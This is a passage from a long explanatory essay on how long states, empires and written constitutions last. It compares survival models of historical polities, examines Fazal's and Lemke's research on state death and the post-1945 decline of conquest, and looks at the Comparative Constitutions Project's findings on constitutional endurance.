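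Wand multiplied the memoryless curve, e^(−λt), where λ is a constant hazard, by the chance that a state lasting t years gets into the dataset, 1 − e^(−μt). That chance is close to zero for a state that lasted a few years and close to one for a state that lasted several centuries. The product describes the lifespans that a researcher would find. He compared this model with the rising-risk model using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and penalises extra parameters. Both models have the same number of parameters, so only their fit affects the comparison. On MOROS, they differed by about 1.1 points, which is negligible. On Seshat, the rising-risk model did somewhat better, but Wand's remained reasonable.

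If Wand's explanation is right, states were less durable than the averages suggest. For example, if a state of any age could expect to last another 150 years on average, and a state that lasted 50 years had an even chance of getting onto the list, about a third of all states would be missing. Those on the list would average 199 years, which implies a 22 percent risk of ending within 50 years, when the true risk would be 28 percent. Wand presents his model as an illustration of the problem, not a refutation. It does show that the list could look almost the same whether young states were at low risk of ending or many of those that ended young were forgotten.

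Ciliberti's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't settle whether lifespans are memoryless either. The test measures the largest gap between the survival curve in the data and the one a theory predicts. The p-value was 0.71, so if lifespans were memoryless, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 71 percent of the time. Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the lifespans are memoryless. With 168 cases, the test rejects a theory at the usual threshold only if the gap exceeds about 10 percentage points.

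The invented hazard in the last table, which climbs from zero, produces a survival curve up to 20 percentage points away from the memoryless one. Ciliberti's test would probably have detected a rise that steep. If a new state starts with half the hazard of a 200-year-old one, the gap is only about 7 points, and the test would usually miss it. With a sample as small as Arbesman's, a gap must reach about 21 points to be statistically significant, so the test could miss even the steep rise. Ciliberti also estimated the mean of his theoretical curve from the same data he was testing, so the true p-value is lower than 0.71, though probably not low enough to reject the theory. His result is therefore evidence against a steep rise among his 168 empires, but it doesn't rule out a gentle one.

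The counts share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, found a constant risk of about 0.35 percent a year in 87 ancient civilisations, nearly the same as Ciliberti's rate. (He gives their half-life as 82 years, but a risk of 0.35 percent a year implies 198.) His data come from Kemp's 2019 list, which Kemp built on Arbesman's work. Seshat, which Scheffer's team used to check MOROS, was also one of the sources for MOROS.

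All these studies are compatible with a roughly constant risk of ending once a state has passed 200 years. They differ on the first two centuries, where the record is least complete. Wand's explanation requires only the ordinary loss of evidence about short-lived states, while the rising-risk model requires a reason why states weaken, and Scheffer and his co-authors have proposed one.

### Slower recovery from shocks

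Droughts, invasions and coups strike both young and old states. Scheffer's team think that old states recover less well, and suggest that environmental damage, inequality or the burden of growing complexity may be responsible. Researchers who study ecosystems and climate detect this kind of weakening by looking for critical slowing down. A system near a tipping point takes longer to return to normal after each disturbance, as a ball rolls back slowly in a shallow bowl. In yearly records, each year then resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation, and the swings become larger.

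In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for both signs among the Pueblo peoples, maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States. Tree rings in the timbers of Pueblo buildings show the year each tree was felled, so the team used the number of trees felled each year to measure construction between AD 500 and 1300. The region went through five transformations in that time. Construction dropped in each, and in most cases people also abandoned old settlements and changed their architecture and pottery.

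Autocorrelation rose for decades before four of the five transformations. The team generated 1,000 artificial series with the same frequencies as the real one and estimated a probability of 0.0038 that chance would produce such a run of rises. Climate alone did not explain the timing. Some poor maize years in the middle of these periods were worse than those at the end, yet no transformation followed them. The exception was the last transformation, in the late 1200s, when a severe climatic downturn coincided with the departure of all the remaining farmers from the Four Corners region.

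This is good evidence that Pueblo society became less resilient before it changed, but weak evidence that states age. The Pueblo periods are phases of a culture rather than states, and all come from one region. Tree felling is an indirect measure of social strain. Every period in the sample ended in a transformation, so the data can't show how often recovery slows without one. Kemp's list for the BBC puts the crises at about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, which leaves gaps of 190, 255 and 140 years. The average gap of 195 years is close to the two centuries in MOROS, but three gaps are too few to establish a typical length.

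Bennett (2022) gets a similar figure from a computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*. It covers large states in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In each state a warrior elite multiplies, and once its numbers in any region reach 85 percent of what that region can support, civil war splits the state in two. States that formed after such a crisis lasted about 200 years. That figure depends on Bennett's assumptions, including a natural population growth rate of up to 1.35 percent a year, so the simulation shows that elite competition could produce such lifespans but not that it did.

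About 30 percent of the simulated states collapsed from within, and neighbours annexed the rest. Whether a state is conquered depends on its neighbours' strength as well as its own condition. Ciliberti explains a constant risk in much the same way, because an empire that has lasted for centuries still competes with rivals that are changing too.

### A curve for territory

A different approach is to follow the size of each empire over time. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fit one equation to the territory of 14 empires, among them the British, the Mongol and Nazi Germany. The equation is

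dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

where x is territory as a share of its peak, t is the number of years since the peak (negative before it), r is the pace of expansion and α is the rate at which the burden of running the empire grows. At the peak, the burden exactly cancels expansion, and afterwards territory shrinks. For Britain the fitted α is about 7 percent a year. The team compare this with the overseas Colonial Service, which grew from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7 percent a year.

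The name "Gompertz" is misleading for anyone interested in risk. In Gompertz's law of human mortality, the risk of death rises exponentially with age, but here the equation describes an empire's area and includes no risk of ending. All 14 empires had already peaked and shrunk when the curve was fitted, and the sample includes none that survived, so it gives no rate of ending at any age. The team left out Rome, Byzantium and the Ottomans because their long plateaus, reforms or recoveries don't match the model's assumptions. They also smoothed some abrupt losses, including Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, although a study of risk would most need to keep such sudden breaks.

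In Ciliberti's broader sample, the pattern of decline differed with how long an empire lasted. He measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically stayed near their largest size until the end. Only the longer-lived ones shrank beforehand, over roughly the last fifth of their lives. A state can also lose territory without ending. The British state survived the loss of nearly all of its empire in the twentieth century.

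### The claim that empires last 250 years

The best-known estimate of how long empires last comes from John Glubb, a British general who had commanded Jordan's army. His 1970s essay *The Fate of Empires* argued that great powers last about 250 years, whatever their technology or form of government. In an extract in Isegoria's *The Lives of Empires*, he compares this with the human lifespan of about seventy years and finds "a remarkable similarity" between the durations of empires in different eras.

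Glubb's average is reasonable. The 11 powers in his table lasted a mean of 238 years, which falls between the means of Arbesman and Ciliberti. It is much harder to believe that all 11 lasted between 207 and 267 years. If powers had the same chance of ending each year, however old they were, and lasted 238 years on average, only about one in 11 would fall in that range. The chance that 11 independent cases all did so would be less than one in 100 billion.

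Glubb's choice of dates explains the similarity. He dated the end of the Roman Empire to AD 180, when Marcus Aurelius died, and the end of the Ottoman Empire to 1570, although the western Roman Empire lasted almost 300 more years and the Ottoman sultans ruled until 1922. He was timing periods of greatness, and because he decided when greatness began and ended, he had a lot of freedom to make the periods match. He also chose the 11 powers, leaving out those that rose and fell within a few decades.

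If an empire's risk of ending is the same at every age and the mean lifespan is Ciliberti's, 29 percent of empires end before age 100, 19 percent last more than 500 years, and only 7 percent end between 225 and 275. Under that constant risk, age 250 has no special significance, though some commentators treat it as a warning for the United States, which turned 250 in July 2026. Under the rising-risk model, the danger would have levelled off by about 1976, two centuries after independence, so the 250th year would be no more dangerous than the 210th or the 400th.

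## States that disappeared after 1816

Political scientists can date the end of a modern state far more precisely than historians can date the end of an ancient empire, because embassies, treaties and international organisations left records. *State Death* (2007), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, was the first book to study these endings systematically. It grew out of her article *State Death in the International System* (2004), which found that conquest and occupation almost stopped ending states after 1945.

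### What Fazal counted

Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Conquest and prolonged occupation count as violent deaths, but a state can also die by joining a federation or by dissolving. A state that later returns counts as a new case. The Netherlands is therefore recorded as a state death in 1940, when Germany occupied it, even though the Dutch government came back in 1945.

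She started from a list of states kept by the Correlates of War Project, a research group that collects data on wars. *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) sets out the rules for inclusion. Before 1920, a state needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. After 1920, a state needs either membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or more than 500,000 people and missions from two major powers.

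The 2004 article used this list. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, 50 of 202 states died, 35 of them violently, and the last death was in 1992. For the book, Fazal loosened the recognition rule because critics had called the list Eurocentric. She explains in *State Membership in the International System* that she searched British and French archives and accepted a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with either country as recognition. This added some polities and gave many others earlier starting dates. Of the 207 states on the new list, 66 had died by 2000, most of them violently, according to Linda Kinstler's Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות* (2026).

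### Deaths per 1,000 state-years

Converting these counts to a yearly rate requires the total number of state-years. The Correlates of War list had 23 states in 1816 and about 65 in the late 1930s. It averaged roughly 41 states over the 130 years to 1945, or about 5,300 state-years, and about 136 states from 1946 to 2000, or about 7,500 state-years.

Eight states left the list after 1945 through merger, conquest or break-up. Syria merged with Egypt in 1958, and Zanzibar merged with Tanganyika in 1964. The others were South Vietnam, Kuwait, East Germany, the two Yemens and Czechoslovakia. Only South Vietnam and Kuwait fell to an invading army. If the 50 state deaths Fazal counts include these eight, the other 42 came earlier.

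| Deaths counted | Period | Deaths | Per 1,000 state-years | 50-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1816–1945 | 42 | 7.9 | 33% |
| All | 1946–2000 | 8 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Violent | 1816–1945 | 33 | 6.2 | 27% |
| Violent | 1946–2000 | 2 | 0.3 | 1% |

Using the book's count of 66 deaths would raise the first rate to at most 11 per 1,000, and probably less, because the additional states also add years to the denominator.

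Fazal writes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. That rate gives 43 deaths, close to the 42 in the table. But the list of states reached a third of its present size only around 1920, so using a third of today's number for the whole period would give 5 deaths per 1,000 state-years instead of about 8.

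Chance alone can't explain the fall in violent state deaths. The 95 percent interval for the earlier rate, based on 33 deaths, is about 4 to 9 per 1,000. The interval for the later rate, based on two deaths, is almost 0 to 1. These intervals assume that the deaths were independent, but about 18 states left the list between 1936 and 1945, including Ethiopia, Germany and Japan. Without that decade, the earlier rate falls to about 3 per 1,000, still more than ten times the later rate.

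Rich democracies also disappeared in the same decade. Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France dropped off the list between 1940 and 1942, after Germany invaded them, and all six were back by 1945. Fazal finds that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later returned, so the rate of permanent violent death before 1945 was closer to 3 per 1,000 than 6.

### The polities that the list leaves out

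For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War list tends to leave out the states that were most at risk of disappearing. It included a state only if Britain and France, the two largest colonial powers, both sent diplomats there. Britain signed treaties with the Indian states of Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab that many Indian leaders took as recognition, but it never opened missions there and later annexed all three. Fazal found that African and Asian countries with only commercial agreements were more likely to disappear than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted consulates and embassies.

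*Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) lists 363 states, using criteria that, unlike the standard list's, do not require a state to host European diplomats. The second version lowers the minimum population to 10,000 and lists 482 states (Butcher and Griffiths 2020, *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*). A state must govern its own population, and its sovereignty must be either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. For 1820, the standard list has 23 states and the ISD has about 219, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, a later book by Butcher and Griffiths. The two counts converge around the First World War, when few independent polities remained outside the standard list.

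These totals give only an approximate rate. About 195 of the 482 states still existed in 2016 and perhaps ten ended after 1945, leaving roughly 275 endings between 1816 and 1945. If the number of states fell steadily from 219 to about 50 by 1914 and then matched the standard list, the period contained about 15,000 state-years. That gives 18 endings per 1,000 state-years, more than twice the rate on the standard list, and a 60 percent risk of a state ending within 50 years. If most endings came late in the century, there were more state-years and the rate was slightly lower, perhaps 17. Both estimates are several times the 3 to 5 per 1,000 found for premodern states and empires.

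Version 2 added 120 states, all of which had ended by 1945. Nearly half ended between 1880 and 1911, most of them in Africa and Southeast Asia as European empires expanded. They include the Benin Empire, which British troops destroyed in 1897, and Klungkung, a kingdom on Bali that the Dutch took over. But nine small German states on the same list ended on 18 August 1866, when they allied with Prussia in what became the North German Confederation. An overall rate of endings counts these alliances and the colonial takeovers in the same way.

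None of the 120 states is in the Americas, although the Comanche of the southern plains kept their independence until the 1870s and the Mapuche of southern Chile until the 1880s. Adding such peoples would probably change the count more than the rate. Twenty of them, each independent for 60 years after 1816, would add 20 endings and 1,200 state-years, so the rate would stay at about 18 per 1,000 state-years.

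The standard list is the closer comparison for a present-day state with embassies and a UN seat. The wider list better measures how dangerous the nineteenth century was for states that the great powers did not treat as equals.

### States between rivals

Fazal's main finding about which states died is that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. Each rival may prefer the buffer to survive as a neutral zone, but each fears that the other will seize it first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Her classic case is Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

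To test the idea she used a Cox model, a standard method for comparing hazards. In outline it is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁·buffer + b₂·after 1945 + b₃·power + b₄·alliance)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can take any shape as time passes. The researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand whether age protects a state. At each death, the model compares the state that died with the others still at risk, and estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard. Fazal took her rivalries from an existing dataset of long-running conflicts, drew lines between the outer borders of each pair of rivals, and counted the states inside as buffers unless an ocean lay between the rivals. Power was an index of national capabilities, and alliances were a yes-or-no entry for each year.

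According to Knowt's account of the results, being a buffer state multiplied the hazard of violent death by about 2.4 and of any death by about 3.1. After 1945, the hazard of violent death was about 94 percent lower. Power and alliances made little difference to violent death. If a state outside any rivalry had a violent-death hazard of 0.5 percent a year before 1945, its 50-year risk was 22 percent, and a buffer state's was 45 percent. After 1945, these risks would be about 1.5 and 3.5 percent, so the period mattered much more than location.

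Fazal's result for buffer states held when she left out the deaths of the Second World War, which partly addresses the worry about linked events. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) describes territorial disputes as another route to state death. If such disputes both create rivalries and cause the deaths of the states involved, lying between rivals may be a symptom of the disputes rather than a cause of state death.

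The political scientist Douglas Lemke tested this in *How States Die* (2025). He studied "territorial contenders" such as Somaliland, which control territory whether or not anyone recognises them. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* found strong support for the buffer effect, and no support for the idea that territorial disagreements were its underlying cause. Buffers were also more likely to lose wars, which partly explains why more of them died.

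### How states have ended since 1945

South Vietnam ended on 30 April 1975, when North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon. The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group that tracks political violence, lists Vietnam as a unification, along with Germany and Yemen. Fazal counts it as a rare post-war conquest of a recognised state. It fits both descriptions, since North Vietnam had always maintained that there was only one Vietnam.

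Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and announced its annexation six days later. The UN Security Council declared the annexation void, and an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army in February 1991. The Correlates of War list records Kuwait's exit in 1990 and its return in 1991, so a state that was gone for seven months accounts for half of the violent state deaths between 1946 and 2000.

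East Germany's freely elected parliament voted in August 1990 to join the Federal Republic, and the union took effect on 3 October.

The three socialist federations broke up within about 18 months of each other, but the lists treat them differently. In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. It split into fifteen states, and Russia took over its seat at the United Nations. Butcher and Griffiths therefore treat the Soviet Union as having continued as Russia, and code Belarus as having seceded from it. The Correlates of War list also treats Russia and the Soviet Union as one state.

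Yugoslavia lost four of its six republics in 1991 and 1992, amid wars that killed more than 100,000 people. The remaining two, Serbia and Montenegro, adopted a new constitution and claimed to be the same state, but the United Nations refused them the old seat and admitted them as a new member only in 2000. The Correlates of War list nevertheless has a single entry for Yugoslavia. Of the three federations, it counts only Czechoslovakia as a state death. Czechoslovakia's parliament dissolved the country at the end of 1992 without a referendum or any fighting.

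Adding the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia would raise the post-war total from eight state deaths to ten, or 1.3 per 1,000 state-years. Seven of the ten occurred between 1990 and 1992, as the Cold War ended, so they are no more independent of one another than the falls of the monarchies between 1917 and 1922.

Fazal also counts some later occupations as violent deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. With these two, there were four violent deaths in about 12,300 state-years from 1946 to 2025, which is still only 0.3 per 1,000.

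### Why conquest became rare

Fazal attributes most of the decline to a norm that states should not take each other's land by force. The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 and the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 contained early versions of it, and the UN Charter made it general in 1945. The United States came out of World War II far stronger than its allies and saw enforcing the norm as part of keeping the world stable. Kuwait's rescue is the clearest example of that enforcement. The norm also fits how powerful states behaved when they invaded. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956, and the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but none of these invasions changed borders.

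On this account, some of the danger moved from states to their governments. Fazal cites research by Boaz Atzili, who argues that secure borders let weak states stay weak. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders.

Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation. They made war between great powers extremely dangerous, so the two superpowers had reason to keep their rivalry from turning into a fight over borders in Europe. This would explain why the states between them survived, though most of the states that gained independence after 1945 had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. Conquest may also have declined because land became less valuable. A country can now buy oil or grain more cheaply than it can conquer and govern the people who produce it, and factories and skills are harder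 to seize than fields. But trade was also extensive before 1914 and did not prevent two world wars.

Fazal accepts that the norm, the bomb, American dominance and the growth of trade all contributed. Their effects are hard to separate statistically because they arrived within a few years of each other, so a variable marking the years after 1945 measures their combined effect. Some of the decline may also come from a fall in the number of large wars, whatever the reason for that fall.

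In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, another chapter of his book, Lemke found that the drop in state deaths after 1945 disappears for sovereign states when he leaves out the developed world. A norm that protects all recognised states should have worked in poorer regions too, so his result fits better with causes concentrated in Europe, such as the nuclear standoff and the American alliance. He also found that unrecognised contenders became less likely to die, which is odd if the cause was a norm meant to protect sovereign states.

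Lemke's work is hard to compare with Fazal's because his definition of state death includes some cases in which a territorial contender replaces the government, as the conflict researcher Kristian Skrede Gleditsch notes in a review of the book. By that standard, a successful rebellion can count as the death of a state even if its borders and UN seat are untouched, whereas Fazal would count it only as a regime change. Gleditsch still thinks the findings as a whole are more consistent with an international society that has rules than with a world governed by power alone.

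The strongest evidence against the norm as a general explanation is that seizures of small territories did not decline, even though attempts to conquer whole states became very rare. Dan Altman (2020) found this in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm*, which compiled attempts since the First World War to conquer all or part of a state. Before 1945, aggressors often started a war and then occupied a large area. More recent aggressors tend to seize a small area quickly, increasingly one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hope the victim will not fight for it. Pakistan followed this pattern in 1999 when it occupied heights near Kargil in Indian-held Kashmir, although India did fight and recovered most of them.

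Altman concludes that states avoid actions likely to cause a war but are much less reluctant to change borders. If he is right, state death will stay rare as long as conquering a whole country brings heavy losses, even if respect for borders weakens. It could become more common if an aggressor expected an easy victory. If Fazal is right, the danger is instead that unpunished violations of borders will make further conquest acceptable.

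### Ukraine and the possible return of conquest

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the most serious challenge to the post-war pattern since Iraq took Kuwait. That September, Vladimir Putin announced the annexation of four provinces that made up almost a fifth of Ukraine, as the historian Jeremi Suri recounts in *Putin's Effort to Make Conquest Acceptable Again*. Nearly five years after the invasion, Ukraine still has its own government and foreign policy, so it does not count as a state death. The case does belong in Altman's data, where its size makes it very unusual.

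Fazal argued soon after the invasion that the world's response would matter as much as Russia's gains. Accepting a limited annexation could damage the norm more than firmly rejecting a larger one, and she thought the weak reaction to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had probably encouraged Putin. She wrote that a puppet government in Kyiv would leave the norm formally intact because Ukraine's borders would survive. But Ukraine could lose control over its foreign policy, which her definition of a living state requires.

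She had warned in her 2007 book that violent state death might return if American power or preferences changed. President Donald Trump recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019, and in 2025 he talked about annexing Canada and Greenland. Other political scientists doubt that conquest will spread widely, because most borders are long settled and a new claim becomes less likely the longer a border goes undisputed. They see the main danger in places with active disputes, such as Taiwan and Kashmir, and in a great power whose aims grow with each success.

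For a forecaster, the choice between these views matters more than the exact post-war rate. Over 50 years, a recognised state's risk of violent death is between 1 and 2 percent at the post-war rate and 27 percent at the pre-1945 rate. Someone who gave a 10 percent chance to a full return of the old rate would estimate an average risk of about 4 percent, with nearly two-thirds of that coming from the chance that the old rate returns.

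## How long written constitutions last

Countries discard their constitutions far more often than they disappear. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2006), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton gave the first results of a project to record every national constitution since 1789. They enlarged the data for a 2007 version of the paper and then for a book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009).

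### What counts as a new constitution

The 2007 data cover 792 constitutions. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82, while the other 192 remained in force. A document counts as a constitution if its title is Constitution, Fundamental Law or Basic Law, if its provisions make it the highest law, or if it creates or suspends an executive or a legislature. About 90 percent qualify by title. The data exclude the United Kingdom, which has no single written text.

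A change counts as an amendment, however large, if politicians follow the amending rules of the existing constitution. If they ignore those rules, the old constitution ends and a new one begins. The US Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its framers bypassed the procedure for amending them. This rule produces some odd results. South Korea overhauled its constitution for each of its six republics by formal amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Where the procedure is unclear, the team follows the label that historians use.

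The rule for distinguishing new constitutions from amended ones generally separates large changes from small ones. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and their predecessors, and 0.98 between amended constitutions and their earlier versions.

### Why the averages conflict

Writers who cite this research put the typical lifespan of a constitution anywhere from 8 to 19 years. Most of the differences come from how they treat constitutions still in force.

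The 2006 paper covered 736 constitutions and found a mean lifespan of 14.9 years and a median of 8. Both figures treat a constitution still in force as if it had ended when the data stopped. Elkins and colleagues don't state this, but their figures for North America show it. The standard deviation there is 61.6 years. The longest-lived constitution that any North American country had discarded, Mexico's of 1857, lasted only 60 years, so the standard deviation could be that large only if the US Constitution, then 217 years old, was included.

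As the data grew, the mean rose to 16 years in the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) and then to 17 in the 2007 paper. A footnote in that paper indicates that its estimates allow for constitutions still in force, but the 17 looks like another plain average, because the Latin American mean is 12.4 years in both papers and 17 does not fit the paper's own survival curve. That curve treats constitutions still in force as censored, meaning their final lifespans are unknown. It has half of all constitutions gone by age 18 and 19 percent remaining at 50. Constitutions that followed it would last about 30 years on average, because a few last very long.

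The conclusion of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* gives a "predicted life expectancy" of 19 years, which *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton 2014) calls the average predicted age at death. It is more likely a median, since a University of Illinois description of the book has "only half live more than nineteen years", and the halfway point on the earlier curve is close to that, at 18. The publisher's version of the same sentence has nine years, and *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law* (Hirschl 2010) also gives nine. Nine is probably the plain median, up from eight in 2006.

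| Figure | What it measures | Constitutions still in force |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 years | Plain median | Probably counted at their age so far |
| 15, 16 or 17 years | Plain mean | Probably counted at their age so far |
| 18 or 19 years | Age by which half have ended, from a survival model or curve | Treated as censored |
| 22 years | Total years lived divided by endings | Treated as censored |

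All of these figures appear to include constitutions still in force. The last one comes from the 2007 paper's count of 571 replacements in 12,454 constitution-years, or 4.6 percent a year. If the risk is constant, that gives a 10-year risk of 37 percent and a 50-year risk of 90 percent. On the survival curve, which does not assume a constant risk, the 50-year risk is 81 percent. For a recognised state since 1945, the 50-year risk of state death from any cause has been about 5 percent.

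Constitutions have lasted about 10 years on average in Africa and 32 in western Europe. Haiti and the Dominican Republic together wrote 53 of the 792 constitutions, and they pull the world average down, as a blogger's *Book Review* suggested, but only slightly. They had been independent for a combined 364 years by 2006, so removing them would raise the mean only from 17 years to just under 18.

### Risk at different ages

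In the 2006 paper, the risk of replacement peaked in a constitution's early forties and again at about 140 years. In the 2007 paper it peaked at about 10 and 35, and in the book only once, at 15. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), Elkins compared this last peak with the one in Norwegian divorces after six years of marriage. Because the peaks moved with each revision, the estimates don't support calling any particular age dangerous.

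The level of risk is also uncertain. In the book, a constitution's risk of ending peaks at 2.7 percent a year and falls to 2 percent by age 50. At those rates, about 60 percent of constitutions would still be in force at age 19, but the book's life expectancy implies that only half would be. The risk figures and the life expectancy must come from different estimates.

Old constitutions seem less likely to be replaced than young ones. Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had reached age 100. That share, 1.5 percent, understates the chance of reaching 100 because most of the 900 are too young to have done so. If about 250 of them date from before 1914, nearly 6 percent of those old enough reached 100. With a constant 4.6 percent risk of replacement each year, less than 1 percent would. Either constitutions become harder to replace as they age, or some countries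 had a low risk from the start. Even very old constitutions can end, as Sweden's did in 1974 after 165 years.

### Shocks and design

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted second terms, but they got them through amendments, and the constitutions survived. A constitution that is easy to amend can therefore last even after its original limits on leaders are removed.

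Besides flexibility, the team links two other design features to endurance, which are detail and inclusion, meaning public involvement in writing or approving the text. People who took part are more likely to know what the constitution forbids, which helps them act together when a leader breaks it. Detailed texts lasted longer than short, general ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that writing a detailed text requires the parties to trust each other, and that its specific promises give more groups a reason to defend it.

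The 2007 paper estimates how much each factor multiplies the yearly risk when the others are held constant.

| Factor | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Coup, in that year and the next two | 2.2 |
| Defeat in war | 1.5 |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 1.12 |
| Each point of movement toward autocracy on a 21-point scale | 1.09 |
| A court or other body that can review laws | 0.57 |
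| The longest text instead of the shortest | 0.26 |
| The easiest amendment rules instead of the hardest | 0.05 |

A coup would raise a constitution's risk of ending from the average of 4.6 percent a year to about 10 percent. The last two rows compare extremes, and few countries differ by that much. In a more ordinary comparison, 70 percent of constitutions with amendment rules one standard deviation easier than average would reach age 50, against 13 percent of those with rules one standard deviation harder. A referendum or an elected constitutional convention lowered the risk in democracies but raised it in the most autocratic states, where a public vote expresses little real consent.

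These effects are less certain than the table suggests. In the 2006 paper, having a body that could review laws nearly tripled the risk, and neither public approval nor length made a clear difference. Only the benefit of flexibility appears in both versions, and the team measured it differently in each. In 2006 they used how often a country had amended its constitution, and in 2007 they used a prediction based largely on the formal rules. Ginsburg and Melton later argued that a country's habit of amending matters more than the formal rules.

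Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Politicians who trust each other are more likely to agree on a long text and to keep it, so length itself may do little to make a constitution last. Hirschl praises the book but notes that it covers social and political conditions less thoroughly than design features, which are easier to count.

### Norway, the United States and the Dominican Republic

Norway's constitution of 1814 fits the theory well. Voters in local parishes chose the assembly that wrote it, and 37 of its 112 members were peasants. Of the 37 national constitutions written up to then, only three were longer. One parliament proposes an amendment, and after an election a later one can pass it with a two-thirds majority. Norwegians have adopted 316 amendments this way, in 67 different years, extending the vote from property holders and officials to all adults and gradually separating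 church and state.

Luck and individual decisions mattered too. In 1940 the German invaders demanded that King Haakon VII accept a government led by Vidkun Quisling, a Norwegian fascist. The king told his cabinet that he would abdicate rather than agree. If he had yielded, Ginsburg and Melton suggest, Norwegians might have wanted a new constitution after the war.

The US Constitution has lasted even longer with none of the three advantages. A small group of men exceeded their instructions to write it, the text is short, and an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Americans have amended it only 27 times, and the Supreme Court has adapted much of the rest by reinterpreting it. Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122. Her long life is not a reason to smoke, and they advise countries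 to copy Norway rather than the United States.

Of the 37 constitutions written up to 1814, only the American and Norwegian ones survive. France's first, of 1791, lasted little more than a year, and fourteen more followed it, as Elkins and colleagues recount in the book's *Introduction*.

The Dominican Republic had the most constitutions of any country in the 2007 data, 29 since 1844, although its government remained authoritarian for most of that time. The number is high partly because Dominican governments often reissued the whole text as a new constitution when they wanted to change a few articles. If Norway had done the same each year it passed amendments, it would have had 68 constitutions in its first two centuries, lasting three years on average.

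### New constitutions and new regimes

A new constitution is weak evidence that a regime has ended. In the 2007 data, only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a substantial move toward democracy or autocracy. Countries also replaced their constitutions within three years of only about half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions to autocracy.

Brazil's constitutions follow its political upheavals closely, but Chile's do not. General Augusto Pinochet took power in 1973 and introduced a constitution in 1980. Chileans returned to democracy in 1990 under that constitution, amended it heavily, and rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. Colombia kept its 1886 constitution through several changes of regime. Sweden in 1974 and Switzerland in 1999 adopted new constitutions while remaining the same democracies, but France's 1958 constitution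 followed a political crisis.

When a regime changes, the new constitution usually comes afterwards. The 2006 paper found a 25 percent chance of a new constitution in the three years after a large shift toward autocracy, against 13 percent in the three years before. For shifts toward democracy, the chances were 29 percent after and 20 percent before. Even countries whose system of government had not changed had about a 10 percent chance of a new constitution within a year on either side. A forecaster who used new constitutions to predict regime change would often be late and raise many false alarms.

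Recent cases follow the same pattern. In April 2026 the Comparative Constitutions Project extended its record of constitutional events through 2025 (*Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*). The update added 74 amendments and new constitutions in Tunisia, Gabon, Togo and Guinea. It also added Syria's interim charter and the suspension of its previous constitution. Soldiers had seized power in Gabon and Guinea one to four years before the new constitutions. Tunisia's president had suspended parliament before he introduced a constitution that strengthened his office. Togo's new constitution moved executive power to a post that the sitting president then took.

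Countries also replaced their constitutions less often in 2024 and 2025 than around 2013. The American Bar Foundation (2013) reported that countries were writing about ten new constitutions a year, or 5 percent of the world's 196 countries. That pace would have produced about twenty in two years. Three of the four new constitutions in the update date from 2024 or 2025, and Syria's interim charter brings the total for those years to four, or about 1 percent of countries a year. Two years can't establish a lasting decline, because new constitutions tend to come in waves after events such as the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

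## How rulers and governments lose power

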